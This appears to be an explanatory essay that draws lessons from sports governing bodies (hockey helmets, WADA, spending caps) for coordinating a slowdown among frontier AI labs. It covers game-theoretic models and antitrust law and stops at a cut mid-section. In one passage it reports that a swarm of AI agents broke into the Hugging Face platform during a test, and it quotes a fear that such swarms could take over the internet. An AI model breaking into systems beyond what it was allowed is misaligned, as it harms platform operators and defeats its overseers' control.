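# What sports governing bodies teach about ending safety races between AI labs

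## Races over helmets, drugs and spending, and the race between AI labs

A sports governing body sets and enforces the rules of a sport. Some of those rules are meant to stop races in which each competitor takes a risk or spends more money because the others do, and nobody is ahead once everyone has done it. In 2026, many of the people who build the most capable AI systems began to describe their industry in similar terms, and some asked for a way to slow it down together. Sports bodies have tried common rules for decades, with mixed results, but few writers have studied that record with AI companies in mind.

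In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins took a stick to the head that injured his brain, and Newsweek looked at why ice hockey players would not wear helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling opened his 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with one player's answer. The player thought it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't." If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind."

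In July 2026 a much larger group gave nearly the same account of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies; Fortune (2026) soon put the number above 1,200. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, and they see a real risk that progress then outruns anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Yet they wrote that each company "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the same is true of each country.

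They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or pausing frontier AI development, by agreement or by rule. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. One market-leading AI company has made the hockey player's offer. According to a contributor to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company said it would expect to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided that others could verify it.

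The hockey player already had a league that could require helmets, while the signatories were asking for tools that do not yet exist. The player was also risking his own head, but if a careless AI company causes a disaster, much of the damage will fall on people who never worked there or bought anything from it. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. It strengthens the public's case for a rule but may well weaken the company's wish for one. That last point is an inference, and the signatories would probably dispute it.

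### Three races in sport

Newsweek reported several reasons why hockey players didn't wear helmets. Bobby Hull, the Chicago star, blamed vanity. Other players feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. This last belief makes helmets a positional race, a contest in which an advantage counts only relative to rivals and so cancels out when everyone takes it. If a player sees the puck better without a helmet, he has an advantage over opponents who wear one. Once they take theirs off too, he loses that advantage, but players still get injured. Personal resolve did little to change this. Green's teammate Don Awrey declared that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't. The National Hockey League began requiring helmets ten years after Green's injury, starting with new players.

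Doping reverses the choice, because the risky act is to take something. A cyclist who injects erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, can ride harder for longer. EPO also thickens his blood, which can kill him. Clean riders who lose to him must then keep losing, quit or inject as well. Cycling's federation and the International Olympic Committee had banned drugs long before they could detect EPO. The turning point was the 1998 Tour de France, when customs officers stopped a Festina team car and found it full of doping products. The next year, sports bodies and governments set up a separate agency to deal with doping.

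With spending, the stakes are mostly financial. A football club that pays more for players can expect to win more matches, but a league has only one champion however much its clubs spend. When all the clubs raise wages, the players gain, but the order of the table may not change much. Some clubs borrow to keep up, and if they fail, their staff, creditors and supporters suffer. In the early 2010s UEFA, the federation for European football, began requiring clubs to spend roughly no more than they earn. In 2021 the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs Formula One, capped how much a team may spend in a year. The spending race is less purely positional than the one over helmets, because more money can also produce faster cars and better football, which spectators enjoy. A cap therefore reduces some of these benefits as well as the waste.

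### Leagues, federations and agencies

These bodies are organized differently, which affects what each can do. The National Hockey League is run by its clubs, whose owners vote on the rules, hire the commissioner and bargain with the players' union. The league has a strong hold on its clubs because a club that leaves has nobody to play against. But because the owners vote, the league can hardly act against the wishes of most of them.

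A federation such as UEFA or the FIA, whose members are usually national associations, has power over competitors because it controls entry to the championships they all want to win. It can therefore impose rules that some teams dislike. Its weakness is that it also promotes the sport and often earns money from it, so uncovering a scandal hurts its own business.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is the remaining kind, an agency for one task. It dates from November 1999, after a conference that the International Olympic Committee called in response to the Festina affair. The public had little trust in the Committee to police doping alone, and governments wanted a share of control. The founders therefore split the funding and board seats between the Olympic movement and governments. WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, keeps the list of banned substances and methods, accredits the laboratories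 that analyse samples, and checks whether other organisations follow the Code. It does little testing itself. National anti-doping agencies and sports federations collect most samples and bring most cases. A federation that wants its sport in the Olympic Games has to accept the Code, and governments back the Code through a 2005 UNESCO treaty.

AI has no organisation with powers like these.

### The labs and what they race for

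A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Several Chinese companies are some months behind. A lab trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The lab then tests the model, adds safeguards, and either releases it or keeps it for internal use.

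A lab can cut corners on safety at any of these stages without looking reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends on what safeguards developers build against misuse and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. All of this takes time. For example, his own company, Anthropic, decided in the autumn that it needed better security and better alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) for its next model, so it delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. A lab that cut corners would have started in November, and outsiders would probably not have noticed.

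Money is part of the reason labs don't always wait. In January Amodei wrote that AI could make "literally trillions of dollars per year", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his conclusion that such a prize makes any restraint very hard. The leads are also short. In the November essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

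Unlike hockey players, labs might also be able to turn an early lead into a larger one. They now use their models to help build the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement, so a lab that gets a better model first can also use it in research first. A hockey player's advantage from going without a helmet disappears once the others do the same. If AI labs' leads do grow, their race is only partly positional, and a lab that believes it can gain a permanent lead has less reason to welcome a rule binding every lab than a hockey player has to welcome a helmet rule. The benefits to users are another reason not to see the race as purely positional, as faster cars are in Formula One.

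Amodei also thinks competition can push companies toward responsible practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then "become much more interested" in it. He calls this a race to the top. This is one chief executive's account of his own firm, but the mechanism is plausible, and hockey lacked it in 1969, when nobody chose a team for its helmets. He does not claim it is enough, and he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

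### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, about six weeks after the employees' statement, Amodei published a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

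He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would therefore have learned little from the extra time. They can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and he believed that even an extra year or two of work on these models could greatly reduce the risk.

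The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support.
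3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is a little like letting in WADA's testers, though the evaluators would have no code or penalties to back them up. The second is like forming a league. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

The other chief executives answered quickly, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He qualified his support elsewhere, saying that pacing does not mean stopping and warning against leaving power over AI with a few entities (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically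 On Team Humanity'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

Musk's reply was the shortest. He posted "Dario is right" and then repeated his older warning that AI as capable as humans is a greater danger than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Agreement of this kind commits a company to little. Four days after the essay, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) named two companies that had committed to embedded evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House has since advocated similar steps in an accord on AI.

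David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to go ahead and slow down but rejected their list of requests. A year before, in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported, he had praised five American companies for "vigorously competing on frontier models". Now he wrote that the labs were the frontier, so if they wanted no superintelligence they had only to "agree not to build it." He accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law (the law against agreements between competitors that restrict competition) "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the labs.

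Sacks is right that no law forces a lab to keep up its speed, but no rule stopped hockey players from wearing helmets either, and most of them still went without. His argument is stronger on numbers. The hockey league had a couple of hundred players, while the AI frontier has perhaps five American companies, so a handful of people could in principle reach an agreement. However, Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together even where the benefit is plain.

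The steps labs have taken alone give some support to both sides. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in. In September OpenAI also delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic had its six weeks, and on 30 November it also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to improve future ones. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought this enough to keep the process from running away without review. Amodei himself called it much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed earlier in the same essay. If he thinks safety requires the longer period, the difference of some six weeks roughly measures how much competition shortened the wait, though he may have had other reasons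 for starting small.

Altman published his own proposal the same day. He and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman wanted limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Reece thought Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman were more concerned with how far ahead of humans it gets.

Some critics think neither goes far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, not one or two. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international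 deal. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, an agreement among American labs alone could not provide them, because their lead over China is a year at most.

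## Checking that competitors would gain from a common rule

Competitors who complain about a race may not want it to end. A football club that complains about wages might only want its rivals to pay less. So before anyone drafts a common rule, it is worth working out whether the competitors would be better off if everyone followed it, and how many would have to follow it before they benefited. Schelling's paper about hockey helmets shows how to do that.

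### Schelling's four conditions

Schelling studied choices between two options, such as wearing a helmet or not, where each person's result also depends on how many others choose each option. He started from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player has a dominant choice, meaning one that leaves him better off whatever the other player does. Each player also wants the other to choose the opposite option. When both make their dominant choice, both end up worse off than if neither had.

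With more than two people, some may hold back while the rest carry on, so the definition needs more care. Schelling set four conditions:

1. Everyone has the same two options, with the same payoffs.
2. Everyone has the same dominant choice.
3. Whichever option a person takes, he does better the more of the others give up their dominant choice.
4. There is some number k, greater than one, such that k people who give up their dominant choice are better off than if nobody had, even though the rest carry on. Fewer than k people are not.

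The number k is the minimum viable coalition. If k equals the number of competitors, a single holdout can make an agreement worthless to everyone who keeps it. If k is smaller, some competitors can start without the rest, though they will resent the free riders who benefit from their restraint.

Newcomers can change k, by an amount that depends on what the coalition does. Schelling compared whalers who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to limit their catch. The lighthouse is worth building once enough owners share the cost, however many other ships use it for free. A catch limit is more fragile, because if enough outsiders hunt as they please, the whalers who hold back won't gain, however many of them there are. Slowing AI development looks more like the catch limit, while paying for shared safety research looks more like the lighthouse. Schelling wrote about neither, so this comparison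 is an inference. If it is right, labs could gain from sharing research with far fewer participants than they would need to gain from slowing down.

### An example with five labs

Suppose five labs each choose between racing and holding back. In this invented example, a lab gains 2 for each other lab that holds back, perhaps because the whole field becomes safer, and loses 3 in business if it holds back itself. If x other labs hold back, a lab gets 2x by racing and 2x − 3 by holding back.

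A lab gets 3 more by racing than by holding back for every value of x, so racing is the dominant choice. If all five labs race, x is 0 and each gets 0. If all five hold back, x is 4 and each gets 8 − 3 = 5. The last column of the table shows the effect of a change to the payoffs, described below.

| Labs holding back | Each lab that races gets | Each lab that holds back gets | The same, with a further loss of 6 while any rival races |
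|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −9 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | −3 |
| 5 | – | 5 | 5 |

If two labs hold back together, each gets −1, which is worse than the 0 each would get if everyone raced. If three hold back, each gets 1, so k is 3.

The two labs that still race get 6 each and would get only 5 if they both joined, so they have no reason to join, even as a pair. Schelling noticed that the first coalition can be large enough to help its members and still leave the rest with no wish to join. The three labs in the coalition could threaten to break up and race, which would cut the other two labs' payoffs from 6 to 0. But the three would also lose their own small gain, so the other two might not believe the threat.

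Falling behind could also be much worse, for example if a rival that races might win something it never has to give back. If this takes a further 6 from any lab that holds back while at least one rival races, four labs that hold back while one races get −3 each. Holding back then leaves labs better off than 0 only if all five do it, so k rises to 5 and every lab has a veto.

This could make an agreement steadier once all five have joined. A lab that breaks away gets 8 instead of 5 only if the others keep holding back. They would be losing 3 each, so they would start racing too, and everyone would be back at 0. A lab therefore can't count on gaining by breaking away unless it can race in secret for long enough to win. One AI company has offered to slow down if the others verifiably do the same, which makes sense given these payoffs.

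### How well helmets fit the model

The player in Schelling's opening quotation said he didn't wear a helmet because the other players didn't. In a strict many-person dilemma, he would go without one even if all the others wore helmets, so the quotation doesn't quite describe a dominant choice.

Players' actual behaviour also fits the strict model poorly. *Waiving Off Safety* (Hockey Blog in Canada, 2020) quotes a statement by the league and the players' union that about 70% of players already wore helmets in 1978–79, the last season before the league's rule. If going bareheaded had been every player's dominant choice, hardly anyone would have worn one.

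Players had other reasons to refuse helmets, some of which weaken as more players wear them. Early models were uncomfortable and fitted badly. Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* reports that Frank Mahovlich of Detroit admitted that players who put one on "have been called 'chicken'". That insult has less force when most players in a league wear helmets than when only three do.

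Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* collects a mix of objections from 1979 newspapers. Don Cherry, who coached the Colorado Rockies, thought fans would no longer notice Toronto's Darryl Sittler without his curly blond hair. Bob Murray of Chicago also worried about fans recognising players, and found helmets uncomfortable. His teammate Doug Wilson had worn one after some concussions but took it off as soon as he could, because he thought he played better without it. Only Wilson's reason is about gaining an edge. The Hockey News attributed the attitude of several late hold-outs to "flow", hockey slang for long hair.

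So the helmet problem was probably part dilemma and part habit. Schelling also allowed for problems of habit, in which people can settle into either of two patterns and may stay stuck in the worse one although they would all prefer the other. Once enough people adopt the better pattern, it keeps itself going. A rule can help with either kind of problem, but it needs much more policing in a strict dilemma, because every competitor is always tempted to cheat.

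A rule can also change what people infer from a choice. Schelling pointed out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet, because the league won't let him bat without one. Similarly, investors and recruits may suspect that a lab that slows down alone can't keep up, but they would have less reason to if every lab had to slow down. This would be a benefit of a common rule that simple payoffs, such as those in the five-lab example, leave out.

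### Frank's secret ballots

The economist Robert Frank used the helmet story in a broader argument about positional races. In a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, he wrote that individual choice works well when people's rewards depend on how they do in absolute terms, but can leave everyone worse off when rewards depend on how they compare with others. Families bid up the price of houses near good schools, yet half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half. Employees work until eight in the evening to win promotion, but when they all do it, their chances stay roughly the same.

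Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. If a worker takes a risky job for $1,000 instead of a safer one for $900, economists conclude that he values the extra safety at less than $100. Frank thought this inference was misleading where relative position matters. The worker may take the risky job only because others will take such jobs and outbid him for a house if he doesn't. Frank argued that we may learn more from the rules people support than from what they do on their own.

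That makes evidence about which rules people support very important, and his own evidence is thin. He wrote that hockey players never wear helmets by choice, yet "almost always favor" a helmet rule if the vote is secret. He gave no date, tally or source for any ballot, and by the late 1970s it was plainly wrong to say that players never chose helmets. He credited Schelling with posing the question, but Schelling's 1973 paper mentions no ballot, only an unnamed player who told Newsweek that nobody would mind a rule. *The New Yorker* (2007) later repeated the claim about secret ballots, again as fact.

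There seems to be no recorded vote behind the claim about helmets. Players may well have felt that way, but the closest evidence is mixed. The Hockey News reported that the union wanted individual choice on visors, the clear shields that protect a player's eyes, and would not accept a rule. Mike Gartner, a union official who wore a visor himself after an eye injury, agreed that players should decide. But OilersNation's *Instigator Rule* (2011) describes a poll of 318 players, run by the union and a television programme, in which players did not want to give up the rule that penalises a player for starting a fight. This suggests that players sometimes support limits on themselves, though the poll wasn't about helmets.

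The employees' statement and the chief executives' endorsements give the AI industry better evidence than hockey had. But a company may endorse a rule publicly to win goodwill, so a secret ballot would be stronger evidence. An outside body could privately ask each lab which rules it would accept if every other lab had to follow them, and publish only the totals. If the labs privately rejected a rule they had publicly endorsed, no one would need to spend years drafting it.

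### Models of the AI race

Researchers have been building formal models of AI races since at least 2016, when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one. Han and colleagues published another in 2020. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarises such models as showing that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when it makes harm more likely.

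*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everybody. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

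Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. These firms would clearly gain from a rule that stopped them all.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors differ from Schelling on what one competitor can achieve alone. In the five-lab example, a lab that holds back doesn't change its rivals' choice, because each of them is always better off by 3 if it races. In the economists' model, firms choose how fast to go. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down somewhat too, and all of them may benefit. If that is how real labs behave, Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new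 model to improve future ones could do some good even before anyone else signs up. But rivals would have to believe that Anthropic will keep the promise and that keeping it really slows the company down.

Funding also has mixed effects in the model. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but below the critical size they can also make it safer, because a firm can spend some of them on safety. The paper therefore makes a case for having fewer firms in some circumstances. That conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the industry's total resources are fixed. It is less clear-cut when a new lab brings in money that the industry would not otherwise have had.

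Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also lead firms to release AI too late instead of racing. In their model, each of two firms can release its AI at once or test it first and release it later. The early firm gets a larger share of the market, but if the two technologies are similar, the later firm learns from the early one's mistakes. Each may then wait for the other to go first, and the public gets a useful product later than it should. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to this waiting game, and then to a point where neither firm would release early even if the two acted together.

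Some races are driven by fear of missing out, where each firm rushes only because it expects the other to rush. Either firm would be easy to persuade to stop if it trusted the other to stop too. However, the model behind this finding is about product releases, and it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more harm. A stolen or uncontrolled AI model might be harder to recall.

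### An experiment with 172 pairs

None of these models shows how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han tested that in an online experiment published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338 players in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between safe and unsafe development. A safe round moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe round moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this grew with the share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

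Under these payoffs, two players who always chose safe would earn about 59 units each over the expected nine rounds. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. A common rule against unsafe play would therefore have helped both players in the 60% and 90% groups and slightly hurt them in the 10% group.

Players often chose unsafe in all three groups. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but they found neither. Looking through the data afterwards, they found that the rival's last move mattered most. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis controlled for. In the type of regression they had planned, the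 effect was smaller and just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. It would be unwise to base policy on the idea that the lab in second place is the dangerous one.

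The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play was caused by competition. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Online volunteers playing for small sums may also have little in common with the head of a lab. The finding that people copy their rivals is the most likely to apply to labs, partly because it agrees with many earlier experiments on repeated games. If labs do the same, others will be more likely to drop a precaution after one lab does.

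### Grace's objection that racing may not pay

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questioned whether the AI race is a dilemma. If powerful AI might kill everyone, including its builders, rushing to build it could be a mistake even for someone entirely selfish. She compared three simple two-player games.

In the arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. In what she called the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anybody builds, and each builder also loses the 1 he spent. The third game is a mixture, in which any building brings a 50% chance of disaster and otherwise the arms race goes on as usual. These are the payoffs to one of the players:

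| Game | Neither builds | You build alone | Your rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Mixture, 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Building is always your best choice in the arms race, and holding back is always best in the suicide race. In the mixture, your best choice is to match your rival. If he holds back, you get 0 by holding back and −1 by building. If he builds, you get −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Both players can therefore hold back without anyone having to punish a breach, as long as each is sure that the other is holding back.

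By the same arithmetic, building is always the better choice while the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never above 90%. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. She reported in Time in 2023 that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. With her original payoffs, a 10% risk still leads to an arms race. But if the loss from a disaster is more than 80, or eight times what a player stands to take from a rival, then at a 10% risk a player does better to hold back if the rival does too. Most people would surely consider human extinction a much greater loss than that.

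The usual argument against holding back is that the rival won't. Tan formalizes this argument in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment although both acknowledge the danger. A disaster would ruin both sides, so it drops out when each side compares its options, and each races even when the race is a bad bet overall. Dziuda explains racing between firms in much the same way.

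Grace's game partly supports this. If the rival will build anyway, your best reply is to build as long as the chance of disaster is below 90%, however terrible the disaster would be, because you would suffer it either way. If the rival is willing to stop, the severity of the disaster does affect your choice, because your own decision to build creates the danger. So Grace and her critics disagree mainly about whether one side can be sure enough that the other has stopped. The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If a second builder does add danger, building is less often the best reply, even to a determined rival.

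Grace's friends also replied that a rival with worse values might win and lock those values in permanently. She doubted that preventing this was worth much extra risk, because people from most countries would probably aim for something similar if they had such powerful help. Her friends answered that a rival might be more foolish or ignore safety research. She then built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of your safety work goes to the rival. Even with only a 7% chance of doom from unsafe AI and a rival who spent nothing on safety, your best choice was to put everything into safety and let the rival win. If less of the benefit reached the rival, the answer could change. Grace didn't think her models were very good, but they do show that "the other side is racing" is a weak argument by itself.

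Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). In its analogy, several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The people are certainly racing, but it doesn't follow that racing is in their interest. Someone who wants to impose the risks of a race on everybody else ought to show that it is.

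If Grace is right, the labs need proof of what the others are doing more than they need heavy penalties. If the race is a true dilemma, they need both. Since nobody knows which it is, and the lab leaders may disagree, it seems safer to plan for the dilemma.

### A final prize, and harm to outsiders

Sports offer their prizes again each season, so a hockey team that loses the championship can try again, and a league can punish this year's cheat next year. Competitors who copy their rival's last move can also deter each other from cheating, because there is always another move. But if one lab could use an early lead to stay ahead for good, its rivals could not retaliate for its last breach. The further loss of 6 in the five-lab example represents the effect of such a lead, and it was enough to raise k from three labs to five.

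No AI lab's lead has been permanent so far, and the gaps between American labs are short enough that those behind have a chance of catching up. But a lab that believes it will soon have AI able to improve itself may act as if the next year will settle the race permanently. This is a reason to reach an agreement early, while several labs still think they could lose.

In sport, much of the harm also falls on the competitors, whereas a careless lab can hurt outsiders. In the five-lab example, the labs would not want a rule if customers and investors paid enough for fast progress to add 7 to the payoff from racing. Each lab would then get 7 if all raced but only 5 if all held back. No coalition of any size would gain by holding back, so there would be no k. If racing also endangered the public, the public would still want the rule, but the labs would have no reason to make it. A government would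 have to impose it, much as a federation sometimes imposes rules that its teams dislike.

Choi and colleagues work out when a single firm's interest would match society's. The ratio of the harm others bear to the damages the firm must pay has to equal the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. For example, if customers gain two dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a third of any harm. No company could pay a third of the cost of a global catastrophe, so liability alone is unlikely to align a firm's interest with society's. When two firms compete, the advantage of being first gives them another reason to release too early.

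A rule can also help the competitors and hurt everyone else. Five labs that agreed to release nothing new for three years might all earn more, while their customers would be worse off. Sacks had this in mind when he accused the labs of wanting to form a cartel. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules not only out of concern for the public but also because the rules ease the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Schelling warned in a footnote that people caught in such a dilemma may be conspirators trying to organize a monopoly, and that getting them to act together "is their problem, not necessarily ours."

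## Making it lawful for competitors to agree

Antitrust law reflects the same suspicion as Schelling's footnote. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can both charge more. Even if they sincerely believe that the town eats too much bread, their customers pay higher prices because of a deal they had no part in. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act therefore prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Labs that agreed to slow AI down would probably limit both.

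US courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They condemn some outright, or "per se", so the plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement, and the defendants can't excuse it by showing that it did some good. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output usually fall into this class. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. In *Rules of the Game*, Pincock and Hanley liken outright bans in antitrust law to sport's ban on performance-enhancing drugs. Both bans apply regardless of whether the sprinter would have won without steroids or the cartel's prices were fair.

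A lot of money depends on which approach the court chooses. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can do the same on behalf of residents. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges.

### How leagues got a hearing

A sports league could hardly survive if courts condemned every agreement between rivals, because its clubs have to agree on almost everything. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had limited how many of its football games each college could televise. The Court would normally have condemned such a restriction on output outright.

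The court instead weighed the television plan's effects. Felstead quotes its judgment that some restraints between competitors are "essential if the product is to be available at all". Colleges sell contests with each other, and they can't hold one until they agree on the size of the field, the number of players and how much violence to allow.

The NCAA still lost, because the Court found that its plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games without making the teams more equal. The plan didn't limit what a college could spend on football, so it was poorly suited to keeping rich colleges from dominating. Because leagues need common rules, the Court was willing to consider the NCAA's justification, but it still expected the plan to do what the NCAA said it was for.

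The clubs of the National Football League (NFL) later jointly gave one company the exclusive right to make caps with team logos, and American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued. The league argued that Section 1 didn't apply at all, because its clubs were in effect a single business, which can't conspire with itself. In American Needle v. NFL (2010), all nine justices disagreed. The clubs have to cooperate to play matches, but each owns its logo and could license it alone. The Court compared them to makers of nuts and makers of bolts, whose agreements can still break the law even though a nut and a bolt work only together.

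Leagues get much stronger protection when they bargain with a players' union. In Brown v. Pro Football (1996), the NFL's clubs imposed the same weekly wage on reserve players after talks with the union deadlocked. Rival employers normally can't fix wages together, but the Supreme Court allowed it because the wage had grown out of collective bargaining, which labour law encourages. The same exemption protects salary caps that players' unions accept. AI labs would struggle to use it, since most of their staff have no union and a model's release date is not a matter of pay or working conditions.

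The case most like a technology race concerned tennis. In the 1970s some players used a "spaghetti" racket, whose double layer of strings put extreme spin on the ball. Tennis authorities banned it, and a manufacturer sued the United States Tennis Association (USTA). In Gunter Harz v. USTA (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the ban under the rule of reason, because the association wanted to preserve the character of the game and the ban went no further than necessary to do so. The association did not sell rackets, so it had no obvious commercial reason to favour one design. AI labs that jointly banned a training method would be more like racket makers banning a rival's racket.

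European courts also weigh sports rules under competition law. In Meca-Medina (2006), two swimmers suspended by their federation for doping challenged the anti-doping rules under that law. The EU's Court of Justice held that sporting rules are not automatically exempt, but it upheld these. A rule that restricts competitors can stand if it serves a legitimate aim and its restrictions are necessary and proportionate.

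In December 2023 the same court narrowed this defence in two judgments, one on football's proposed Super League and one on the International Skating Union's penalties for skaters who joined unauthorised events. It held that a federation with the power to approve rival competitions must use transparent, objective and proportionate criteria. It also held that parties cannot use the Meca-Medina defence for an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. They must instead prove that the agreement brings real gains and that consumers get a fair share of them.

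Both points would probably matter for AI. European regulators could well treat a joint pause as an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. If the largest labs set up a body to decide who may train a powerful model, they would, like the skating federation, have power over newcomers who want to compete with them.

### Four ways to pause

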